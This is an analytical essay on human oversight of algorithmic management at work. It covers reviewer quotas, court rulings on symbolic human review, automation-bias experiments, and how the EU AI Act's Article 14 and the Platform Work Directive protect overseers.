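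A manager measured on throughput has reason to keep spare staff and hide them. Suppose an area needs 50 people to handle 12,000 packages in ten hours, and its manager keeps 55 in case of a late rush. The extra five make the area less likely to fall behind, but they also lower throughput from 24 packages per worker per hour to 21.8. The manager can keep the figure at 24 by recording their 50 hours under another activity, while another area may be five people short.

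In this example, the override is usable because the manager gets most of the benefit and another manager bears the burden. The reviewer has the opposite problem, because the reviewer spends the time and the driver gets the account back. A firm that judges managers by their own areas can therefore expect too few overrides that help other people and too many that protect the managers' own figures. Removing the override would stop managers from using it to protect their figures, but it would also stop them from keeping staff for a rush the software failed to predict.

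A German logistics company reduced some of the pressure by separating measurement from discipline. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) describes how the company, which it calls LogisticsCorp, introduced sensors that record workers' movements. The software could have monitored individuals in real time, but an agreement with the works council, the elected body that represents employees, made participation voluntary, kept the data anonymous and banned measurement during breaks. Local managers checked the results for plausibility, and the company said no decision followed automatically from them.

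A manager there can reject a conclusion without deciding whether a particular worker gets a warning. Some pressure remains, because the company expected to use the best sites' figures to set targets for the others. Some workers called themselves "lab rats", and those who distrusted the measurement took down sensors or deliberately worked slowly. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power, even though management did not intend to monitor them.

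### When human review is only symbolic

European data protection law treats a decision differently if a person is meaningfully involved in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

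A firm can avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. This gives it a reason to employ reviewers, but no particular reason to give them enough time. European regulators anticipated this problem in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not cover what happens to a reviewer who changes too many decisions.

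The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to Uber on April 4, 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers, most of them British, over alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that specialists in its risk team had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a "purely symbolic act".

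Uber lost the point mainly because it failed to show what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and because nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The ruling doesn't establish that the reviewers were careless or short of time, but it does put pressure on companies to produce evidence of the review, which a deactivated driver cannot obtain alone. In a related ruling on the same day, the court ordered Uber to explain more about how its software set fares and assigned trips. Later in 2023, another Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving two of the deactivated drivers the explanation it owed them.

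The value of requiring two people to approve a deactivation depends on whether each investigates independently. Suppose one reviewer working alone would catch half of all mistaken deactivations. Two who investigate independently would catch three-quarters, because either can block the decision. If the second reviewer is behind on the day's cases and trusts the first, the pair would still catch only half. The company's records would show two approvals for each deactivation in both situations.

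In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also considered how much influence a human reviewer really has. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and banks used the score when deciding on loans. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's choice "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

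That reasoning could extend to employers. If a reviewer confirms nearly every deactivation the software proposes, a driver could argue that the software's proposal is the real decision, whatever the reviewer's title. The argument would be weaker if the software were nearly always right. A court would then want to know what the reviewer looked at, how long the review took and what happened when the software was wrong.

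In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually determined the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Such an explanation would also help a reviewer. A driver who knows that the software flagged three long trips can send evidence about those trips, and the reviewer needs less time to find the error.

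### Staff who had to stay close to the software

Courts rarely see the targets that reviewers work under, but the American health news site STAT obtained one in 2023. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages care for older patients recovering in nursing homes. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will stay by comparing the patient with records of past patients. STAT reported that the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023.

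For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the company applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group, the manager would have somewhat more freedom. Twenty patients with predicted stays of 17 days would have a combined 340 days, so the manager could go over by 3.4 days in total. One patient who developed an infection and needed four more days would exceed that allowance, unless another went home early.

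A quota of cases per shift discourages reversals only because they take time. This target measures case managers by how far they depart from the prediction, so overriding it worsens their figure however quickly they do it. The prediction also can't be as precise as the target requires. Two patients of the same age with the same broken hip may recover at very different speeds, and an algorithm that is right on average will be several days off for many patients.

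UnitedHealth said that nH Predict was a guide to help families and care providers plan, and that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said that doctors employed as medical directors made the refusals, following the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. That may accurately describe who signed the refusals, but case managers gave the medical directors information and dealt with the nursing homes, so a target for case managers could influence a decision that a doctor formally made.

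A lawsuit on behalf of patients alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show how often the algorithm is wrong overall. Out of 10,000 refusals, there would be 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest may be much lower, but it could still be high enough that thousands of patients left care too soon or paid for it themselves.

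From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from employment, could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but official figures showed that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system and attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The 1% figure cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, or how many profiles were wrong.

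It also leaves out overrides that took place before the software produced a result. Researchers who interviewed the clerks found that some adjusted how they asked the questions or entered the answers to get the profile they thought suitable. The software recorded these cases as agreement between clerk and algorithm, so the overrides were hidden, like those of the drivers who avoided ride requests without declining them. This didn't help unemployed people whose clerks didn't know how to do it or were unwilling to try.

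Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government should have set out the use of personal data in a statute. The government abolished profiling the following year. Clerks could change a profile, but this had done little to prevent the problems that led to the challenge.

### What happens when people have less time to disagree

Laboratory experiments can separate time pressure from fear of a supervisor, because participants usually have no job to lose. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict students' results with the help of an AI system, and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds for each decision. Participants with more time were more likely to reject the system's advice when it was wrong. The researchers argue that people start from the suggested answer and need time to move away from it.

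If that is right, a firm can improve reviews without hiring anyone by giving reviewers more time for cases where the software's confidence is lowest and less for those where it is nearly always correct. The method fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. For example, a faked GPS signal might lead it to flag an honest driver's trips as almost certainly fraudulent, and the reviewer would then have little time to catch the error.

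Automation bias can also affect professionals. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases, experts who had been right at first changed their answer because of bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the wrong estimate.

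The study is small, and its experts formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's. A reviewer of deactivations normally sees the software's conclusion first, so may have no initial view to give up. The study is still a useful warning against judging a quota only by how often reviewers agree with the software, because that rate could stay the same while the mistakes became more serious.

Time pressure does not always increase reliance on bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and varied the kind of AI help they received. Deadlines changed which kind worked best, and people who tended to rely on the AI too much used it differently from those who didn't. When the software's advice is usually correct, a reviewer with 80 cases a shift may do better to accept it quickly on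 the easy ones than to give all 80 the same hurried attention.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) came closer to workplace conditions by varying financial incentives as well as time limits while participants used AI advice to identify fake reviews. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved participants' use of the advice, and others made it worse. The stakes were low and the task was short, so we can't infer from this experiment how a clerk who needs the job would respond to a supervisor's disapproval.

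Experiments like these mostly detect errors that people fail to notice. They can't distinguish a reviewer who misses a mistaken deactivation from one who recognises the mistake and confirms it anyway to stay on target, unless the researchers also ask for the reviewer's private opinion.

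## What Article 14 of the AI Act requires and what it leaves out

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It deals directly with mistakes that a reviewer fails to notice but doesn't mention quotas, pay or discipline. The Act therefore helps a reviewer who is short of time only if regulators and courts broadly interpret some of its general words, such as "effectively" and "support".

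None of this binds employers yet. The rules for employment systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The oversight rule stayed the same, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of that date, marks no amendments to it.

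High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and the law firm COBALT points out that the law doesn't define a substantial change. A company that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to comply with Article 14.

### Which software the rules cover

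Article 14 applies to software only if it is an AI system and its intended use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

The list of high-risk uses is in Annex III. Its employment entry covers recruitment software and, for people already at work, software intended to:

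- make decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination;
- allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics;
- monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour.

In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this entry includes platform workers and other self-employed people, and permanently closing a worker's account can count as termination. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

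The table applies these rules to four kinds of workplace software.

| Software | Is it an AI system? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Probably, if it learns travel times from data | Not if it only suggests a route; yes if it also evaluates how closely drivers follow it |
| Dispatcher that uses acceptance rates or ratings | Probably, if it predicts or ranks | Yes |
| Performance score | Yes if a model infers the score; doubtful if it is simple arithmetic | Yes, if it is an AI system |
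| Fixed strike counter | Probably not | No, unless it forms part of a larger AI system |

The route planner is the hardest to classify. One of the Commission's examples of software outside the entry is a tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers. Couriers can ignore the suggestions without being penalised or losing access to future work, and the platform keeps no record of who ignored them. A planner that only suggests a route should fall outside for the same reasons. But the Commission counts adherence to workplace rules as behaviour, so a planner that scores drivers on keeping to the route would be high-risk. A penalty for leaving the route can therefore bring software under Article 14, although Article 14 doesn't expressly require the company to remove the penalty.

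According to the European Commission, a dispatch system that sends each job to the nearest available worker will generally not be high-risk, because distance has nothing to do with the worker's behaviour. A system that withholds delivery slots from people with low acceptance rates will be high-risk. Uber said in 2015 that it sent requests to the closest driver, which would fall outside the high-risk category. Sending more exclusive requests to Gold drivers looks much more like allocation by behaviour in cities where drivers need a high acceptance rate to reach Gold.

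Amazon's tool for moving warehouse staff would be a borderline case in Europe. If it only compared the number of people in each area with the number of packages, it probably wouldn't be allocating tasks by individual behaviour, and Article 14 wouldn't require that managers be able to override it. If it chose whom to move by how fast each person worked, it would be high-risk and Article 14 would apply.

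Performance scores seem to fit the entry easily, since the Commission's examples include software that rates workers on deliveries per hour or marks them down for declining tasks. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or place them on the market, can exempt software from the high-risk category if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents before an assessment, but not if it profiles people. Profiling includes evaluating people's reliability or performance at work. Adding a human reviewer is not enough alone to take software out of the high-risk category, whereas a company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a person meaningfully in the decision.

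It is unclear whether a simple score counts as an AI system. Working out a picker's hourly rate takes only division, so an employer could argue that the figure involves no inference, however much depends on it. The Commission gives the example of a tutoring platform that combines ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score, then suspends tutors who stay below four out of five for three weeks. It classifies this system as high-risk but doesn't explain which part of it involves inference.

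A strike counter that adds one strike for each late delivery and closes the account after three is even simpler. It follows a rule written by a person, so it is probably outside the Act, even though it can end a driver's work. The Act might apply if AI decided what earned a strike, for example by judging from camera footage whether a driver was distracted. The Commission warns that it will assess split systems as a whole, but this warning concerns combinations of several AI systems, so a company could still argue that the counter was separate.

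Article 14 would probably cover a model that factors in a driver's reasons for being late, but probably not a counter that records only the lateness. An employer could therefore reduce its legal duties by choosing the counter, even though it can't distinguish justified lateness from unjustified lateness.

### Drivers and pickers are rarely the overseers

The overseer is a person whom the deployer, the organisation using the system, has assigned to oversee it. A driver who leaves the route or a picker who slows down to lift safely usually has no such assignment. In the Act's terms, they are people affected by the system. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't give workers a right to depart from the system's instructions.

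Neither article stops a company from naming its drivers as overseers. It might do so to present a driver's freedom to ignore a request as human oversight. But the company would have to give those drivers training, authority and support, and allow them to disregard the software "in any particular situation". It would then be hard to justify giving them a strike for doing so. Drivers would also make poor overseers of their own scores, since they have an interest in the result.

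Supervisors and appeal reviewers are more likely than drivers to be the overseers under Article 14. The article may therefore help drivers indirectly, by making it more likely that someone cancels an unfair penalty, but it does not protect a driver at the moment they choose another road to avoid a hazardous street.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Because this duty concerns design, the provider has not obviously done anything wrong if an employer buys a well-designed system and then gives its reviewers six minutes a case.

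Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Because this aim concerns results, lawyers can test oversight against it. If a reviewer realises that the software is about to deactivate an honest driver's account but confirms the decision because 20 more cases are waiting, the review has not reduced the risk.

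Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the software, such as a screen that shows the driver's explanation beside the accusation. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a minimum time for each case.

Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

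- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These abilities address most of the usual reasons people don't override software. Points (a) and (c) help a person who lacks information, (b) concerns excessive trust, and (d) and (e) provide the power to act. Article 26 adds competence and training, which should help a dispatcher whose skills have faded. But an overseer with all of these abilities could still lose a bonus for using them.

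Paragraph 5 applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before the deployer acts on an identification, two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 has no such rule for employment decisions. It doesn't require anyone to check each deactivation, and an employer could appoint one person to oversee thousands of decisions if it could defend that as proportionate.

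### What the employer owes the overseer

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Omnibus did not change this sentence either, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A company that breaks the rules for deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

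Other duties in Article 26 are relevant to the burden that an override places on a reviewer. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, tell the provider about relevant problems, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Logs that recorded when reviewers opened and closed each case would show whether reviewers reversed decisions less often on busy days.

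Article 26(3), however, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. An employer would probably cite this provision if a regulator objected to its quotas.

### The case that the Act ignores incentives

On a narrow reading, an employer complies once its overseers are trained, know about automation bias and have a working way to reverse decisions. Much of the wording supports this reading. Paragraph 4 covers what overseers are able to do, and a reviewer who would miss a target by reversing a decision is still technically able to reverse it.

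The Act also names automation bias as a danger and prescribes awareness as the remedy. That makes sense for reviewers who trust the software too much, but it doesn't help those who already think the software is wrong. Lawmakers could have named reviewers' targets as well, had they been equally worried about them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted a few months after the AI Act, expressly protects overseers from dismissal and other punishment for doing their job.

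The division of work between provider and deployer also matters. Suppose a provider sells the same review software to two employers, with the same training and the same button for reversing a decision. One employer sets a target of 40 cases a shift and the other sets 80. On the invented figures used earlier, reviewers at the first company have time to correct every error, while those at the second have to leave 20 out of 24 uncorrected. The provider may never learn about either target.

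### The case for a broader reading

The broader reading starts with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 and the aim in paragraph 2. Oversight is hard to call effective if 20 of 24 errors have to stand because the reviewer has run out of time. Paragraph 4(d) also requires that an overseer be able to override "in any particular situation", which ought to include the last hour of a busy shift.

"Support" is probably the most useful word in Article 26(2) for a reviewer with too many cases. Article 14(5) requires the people who verify biometric identifications to have competence, training and authority. Article 26(2) requires all three and adds the necessary support, so support should mean something more, plausibly enough time and enough colleagues. A technical help desk alone would hardly meet the needs of a reviewer whose main problem is the quota, though an employer might argue that this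 is what support means.

"Authority" could be read to include protection from punishment for overriding the software. If a manager disciplines any reviewer who reverses more than 5% of decisions, a reviewer who has reached that limit still has a working override button but risks discipline for using it, even if the job description permits overrides. It would be strange to say that this reviewer has the authority to override the software in any particular case.

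Article 26(3) protects the employer's freedom to organise its resources, but only for the purpose of carrying out oversight measures. An employer can therefore choose which reviewers work on Monday and how they divide the cases, but it shouldn't be able to set staffing so low that the measures can't work.

As for providers who can't see the targets, many of the largest users of algorithmic management build their own software. A platform that develops its own dispatcher is both provider and deployer, and it knows its reviewers' targets because it sets them. Other providers can limit a customer's targets through the instructions for use. If confirming a decision takes five minutes, reversing one takes 25, and the provider expects 30% of decisions to be wrong, the average case needs

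0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 11 minutes

A shift of 480 minutes then has room for 43 cases. If the provider wrote that limit into its instructions, an employer that demanded 80 would break Article 26(1), regardless of what "support" means.

Providers have a commercial reason not to include a caseload limit in their instructions. A customer comparing two products may prefer the one whose manual allows 80 cases a shift or sets no limit. A provider that set a limit would also have to admit that it expects a high error rate, which could make the product harder to sell. Limits in the instructions could solve much of the problem, but providers probably won't include them unless a standard or a regulator requires every provider to do so.

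### Which reading is more likely to prevail

The text supports the broad reading on time but is less clear on penalties. Overseers can't do what paragraph 4 describes without enough time, and the duty to provide it can reasonably be read into "necessary support". A direct penalty for reversing decisions is also hard to reconcile with authority. The Act gives much less protection to a reviewer who fears that a poor throughput figure will keep them from being promoted next year. Their employer could say that it measures everybody's output and has never punished anyone for a reversal.

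The recitals help only a little. Under Recital 73, overseers should have the competence, training and authority to carry out their role, and under Recital 91, deployers should ensure that they can fulfil their tasks "properly". Neither mentions time, targets or protection from discipline. The word "properly" somewhat supports the broad reading, but an employer's lawyers could fairly argue that a single adverb is weak evidence for it.

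Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and it plans separate guidelines on how to comply. One example in the draft describes a ride-hailing platform where humans formally oversee pay, but appeals rarely change anything and the algorithm decides pay in practice. The Commission uses this example to classify the system, not to judge its oversight. If it took the same approach to compliance, it would have to ask whether overseers actually change wrong decisions.

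A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), fits the narrow reading better. Its summary lists the powers to override and stop a system under overseers' awareness of their autonomy. A reviewer with 80 cases may be aware of their autonomy and still have no time to exercise it. The guide also recommends setting up a governance model for oversight, where an employer could choose to address workloads.

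Technical standards may matter more in practice, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

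The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and its public consultation ended on October 7, 2026. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it includes requirements and guidance, applies to every sector, and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These include platforms that build their own software. The standard may be less useful on quotas for employers that buy their software, because it is written mainly for the seller. It could help most by requiring providers to state how long an adequate review takes.

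Until regulators or the EU's Court of Justice decide otherwise, many companies will probably follow the narrow reading, because training records and a reversal button are easy to document. The broad reading is the better interpretation of the Act, at least on the question of time, but an overseer would take a considerable risk by relying on it against an employer today.

### Whether better oversight rules would be enough

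Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Requiring oversight anyway can justify the use of faulty software and move the blame from the agency that chose it to the clerk who operates it.

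If Green is right, removing the penalty for overriding would achieve less than supporters of the broad reading hope. Reviewers with plenty of time would still miss many errors and reverse some correct decisions. The evidence on bail judges and hiring managers supports this, although the child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania and some of the overrides at Zalando suggest that people can sometimes review decisions well.

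Green proposes making institutions responsible instead of individual overseers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, then submit that justification to public review. This could address incentives better than Article 14 does if the agency tested its staff under their normal workload. Testing them in a quiet room with no quota would overstate how well they can oversee the algorithm.

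The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the bias also depends on design and on the overseer's working conditions, which the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address. They question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias itself, and suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

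### Testing oversight with planted errors

Regulators will need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with practical tests. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much and has a stop button. In a practical test, researchers would watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode those outputs correctly.

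Checklists are cheap, but an employer can pass one even if its overseers never correct an error. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Practical tests provide evidence of results, but they require money and expertise, and what works for one job may not work for another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them. The researchers suggest combining the methods, for instance by requiring a practical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. They mention job design and working conditions as part of oversight but do not discuss productivity targets.

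One way to include targets would be to plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work. The employer would add invented cases in which the software was wrong, and others in which it was right, so that a reviewer who reversed everything would not score well. Because the cases are invented, no driver loses an account if the reviewer gets one wrong. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

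To measure the effect of the quota, the employer could vary it at random from day to day. After each shift, someone independent of the employer would ask the reviewers privately which of a mixed set of decisions they had thought were wrong. Suppose reviewers receive 100 planted errors on days with a target of 80 cases and another 100 on days with a target of 40, with these invented results:

| What happened to the planted errors | 80 cases a shift | 40 cases a shift |
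|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reversed the decision | 20 | 70 |
| The reviewer thought it was wrong but confirmed it | 35 | 5 |
| The reviewer did not notice the error | 45 | 25 |

The lower target leads to 50 more reversals. Thirty correct errors that reviewers would otherwise have recognised but left alone, and 20 correct errors they would have missed. Better training might reduce the number they miss, but it would do little about the 35 they knowingly confirmed. A checklist would give the same result at both targets, because the reviewers' training, formal powers and software did not change.

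AESIA's guide already includes "forced error", the deliberate use of errors, among its measures for keeping overseers aware. Using such errors to examine the employer's targets would go further. Under a narrow reading, an employer could accept the results in the table and still claim to comply, because its reviewers were able to reverse every planted error. Under a broad reading, the 35 errors would be strong evidence that the employer had not given its reviewers enough support.

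The test has practical problems. Reviewers who know about it may be more careful than usual, which would make the oversight look better than it is. A small company might plant only ten errors at each target, and with so few, a rise from two reversals to four could easily be chance. The private answers also depend on reviewers feeling able to be honest. An employer that used the results to rank its reviewers would give them a reason to hide the errors they had knowingly confirmed, and would add another productivity metric to the job.

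## Rules and designs that lower the cost of intervening

Employers and lawmakers who want people to use their overrides can reduce the penalty for deviating, allow more time to reverse a decision, or protect the reviewer's job. The EU's Platform Work Directive does all three to some extent, but only for people who work through apps. American laws mostly deal with penalties and time. Many of the details depend on how companies design scores and staff appeals.

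### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) applies to digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Under Article 10(2), platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. The people who do this must have competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". Platforms may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them adversely for doing this work.

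A platform that fired a reviewer for reversing too many deactivations would clearly break this rule. A lost bonus is harder to classify. Suppose a platform pays an extra €200 a month to reviewers who close 80 cases a shift, and one reviewer closes only 43 because she corrects every error she finds. She could call the loss adverse treatment, but the platform would reply that it treats everyone who closes 43 cases the same way. She might also struggle to prove her case, because she is an office reviewer and doesn't do platform work. Article 23 can make a platform prove it had another reason for dismissing someone who used their rights, but only if that person does platform work.

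The protection might not cover every reviewer either. It applies to people whom the platform has put in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Article 11 requires platforms to provide contact persons who discuss decisions with workers, but it doesn't repeat the protection for them. A platform could argue that its appeals staff come under Article 11 alone. National laws could prevent this by protecting anyone with the power to reverse a decision.

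Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. One disadvantage is that the software can't suspend a driver's account alone if a thief takes it over at 3 a.m., so the platform needs somebody on duty. The article also sets no minimum time for the decision. A person who approves a closure every ten seconds might satisfy it, and a regulator would have to rely on the staffing rule to object.

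Under Article 11, platforms must give workers written reasons for suspending or closing an account by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or pay compensation if it can't. Read literally, this means the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the reply is due. If a driver asks for a review ten days after losing an account, the reply is due by day 24, but the correction is due by day 14. Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, so some drivers may have to use that regulation's complaints procedure instead.

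Article 12 bans platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. It also requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents, stress and physical strain. A delivery deadline that riders can meet only by running red lights seems an obvious breach. It is less clear whether a platform may keep shortening a deadline that riders can still meet without running them.

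Unlike Articles 10 and 11, Article 12 covers only platform workers who are employees or whom the law treats as employees. A self-employed rider may therefore have to establish employee status before challenging the deadline. The directive makes this easier by presuming employment when the facts indicate direction and control, and requiring the platform to prove otherwise. Article 12 doesn't protect appeal reviewers from their own quotas, because they don't do platform work.

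These articles make it more likely that a driver who left the route for a good reason can get the penalty cancelled, but none of them gives a driver the right to leave it.

### How the directive compares with the AI Act

The directive is more explicit than the AI Act about the overseer's working conditions.

| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Automated systems that monitor workers, or take or support significant decisions about them | High-risk AI systems |
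| Employers | Digital labour platforms | All sectors |
| Staffing | "Sufficient human resources" | "Necessary support" |
| Power to override | Required | Required |
| Punishing overseers | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Account closure | A human must decide | No specific rule |
| Workers' right to challenge a decision | Explanation and review | Explanation of some decisions, no review |
| Undue pressure on workers | Banned for employed platform workers | No specific rule |
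| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for Articles 7–11; national penalties for Article 12 | €15 million or 3% for deployers |
| Timing | National laws due by December 2, 2026 | Employment rules apply from December 2, 2027 |

The directive's definition of the software doesn't require AI, so it covers even a program that simply counts strikes against a driver, which is probably outside the AI Act.

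EPRS (2026) notes that the AI Act places fewer duties on deployers than on providers. Its advantage over the Platform Work Directive is that it also covers warehouses and offices, and requires developers to build in the means of overriding their software. A platform that uses high-risk AI will eventually have to comply with both laws. The directive would then protect its reviewers from punishment, and the AI Act would give them software they can understand and stop.

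The 4% fine does not apply to the ban on undue pressure, which is probably the directive's most useful rule for a rider facing an impossible deadline. Each country sets its own penalties for breaking the ban. These must be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate", but a small national fine could still cost a platform less than relaxing its deadlines.

### Four countries on time

Only four EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to Stawiska (2026). Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

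*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported just before the deadline that eight other countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't even published a draft law. Stawiska reports that unions also fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour law, although under Article 26 of the directive it is not a valid reason for doing so.

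Until a country passes its law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for being late, but this takes time. Simet and Bacciarelli mention a €34 million fine for Germany in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers, which had a deadline of December 2021.

Regulators can meanwhile enforce the GDPR. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers without properly informing them or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The software could suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could permanently close an account. The case followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

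The €825 million fine would have paid for 2,750 reviewers throughout those five years, assuming each cost €60,000 a year. A company that expected such a fine would have a strong financial reason to hire reviewers. But the fine came almost four years after the period ended, and paying it doesn't return lost earnings to the drivers. Other companies can mainly learn from it that a person must review these decisions, but it doesn't establish how long that person should have for each one.

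Good reviews of deactivations could matter to many workers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Almost half of those, or about 15 of every 100 workers surveyed, were later cleared. The survey relies on the workers' own accounts.

### Proposals for other workplaces

The European Commission plans to propose a Quality Jobs Act that would extend some protections to ordinary employment. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five priorities. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose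 one directive or several.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to include independent human review, risk assessments before and during use, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They point out that software can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) also discusses algorithmic management in its reply to the first consultation. IndustriAll Europe reports that European unions want rules based on a "human in control principle".

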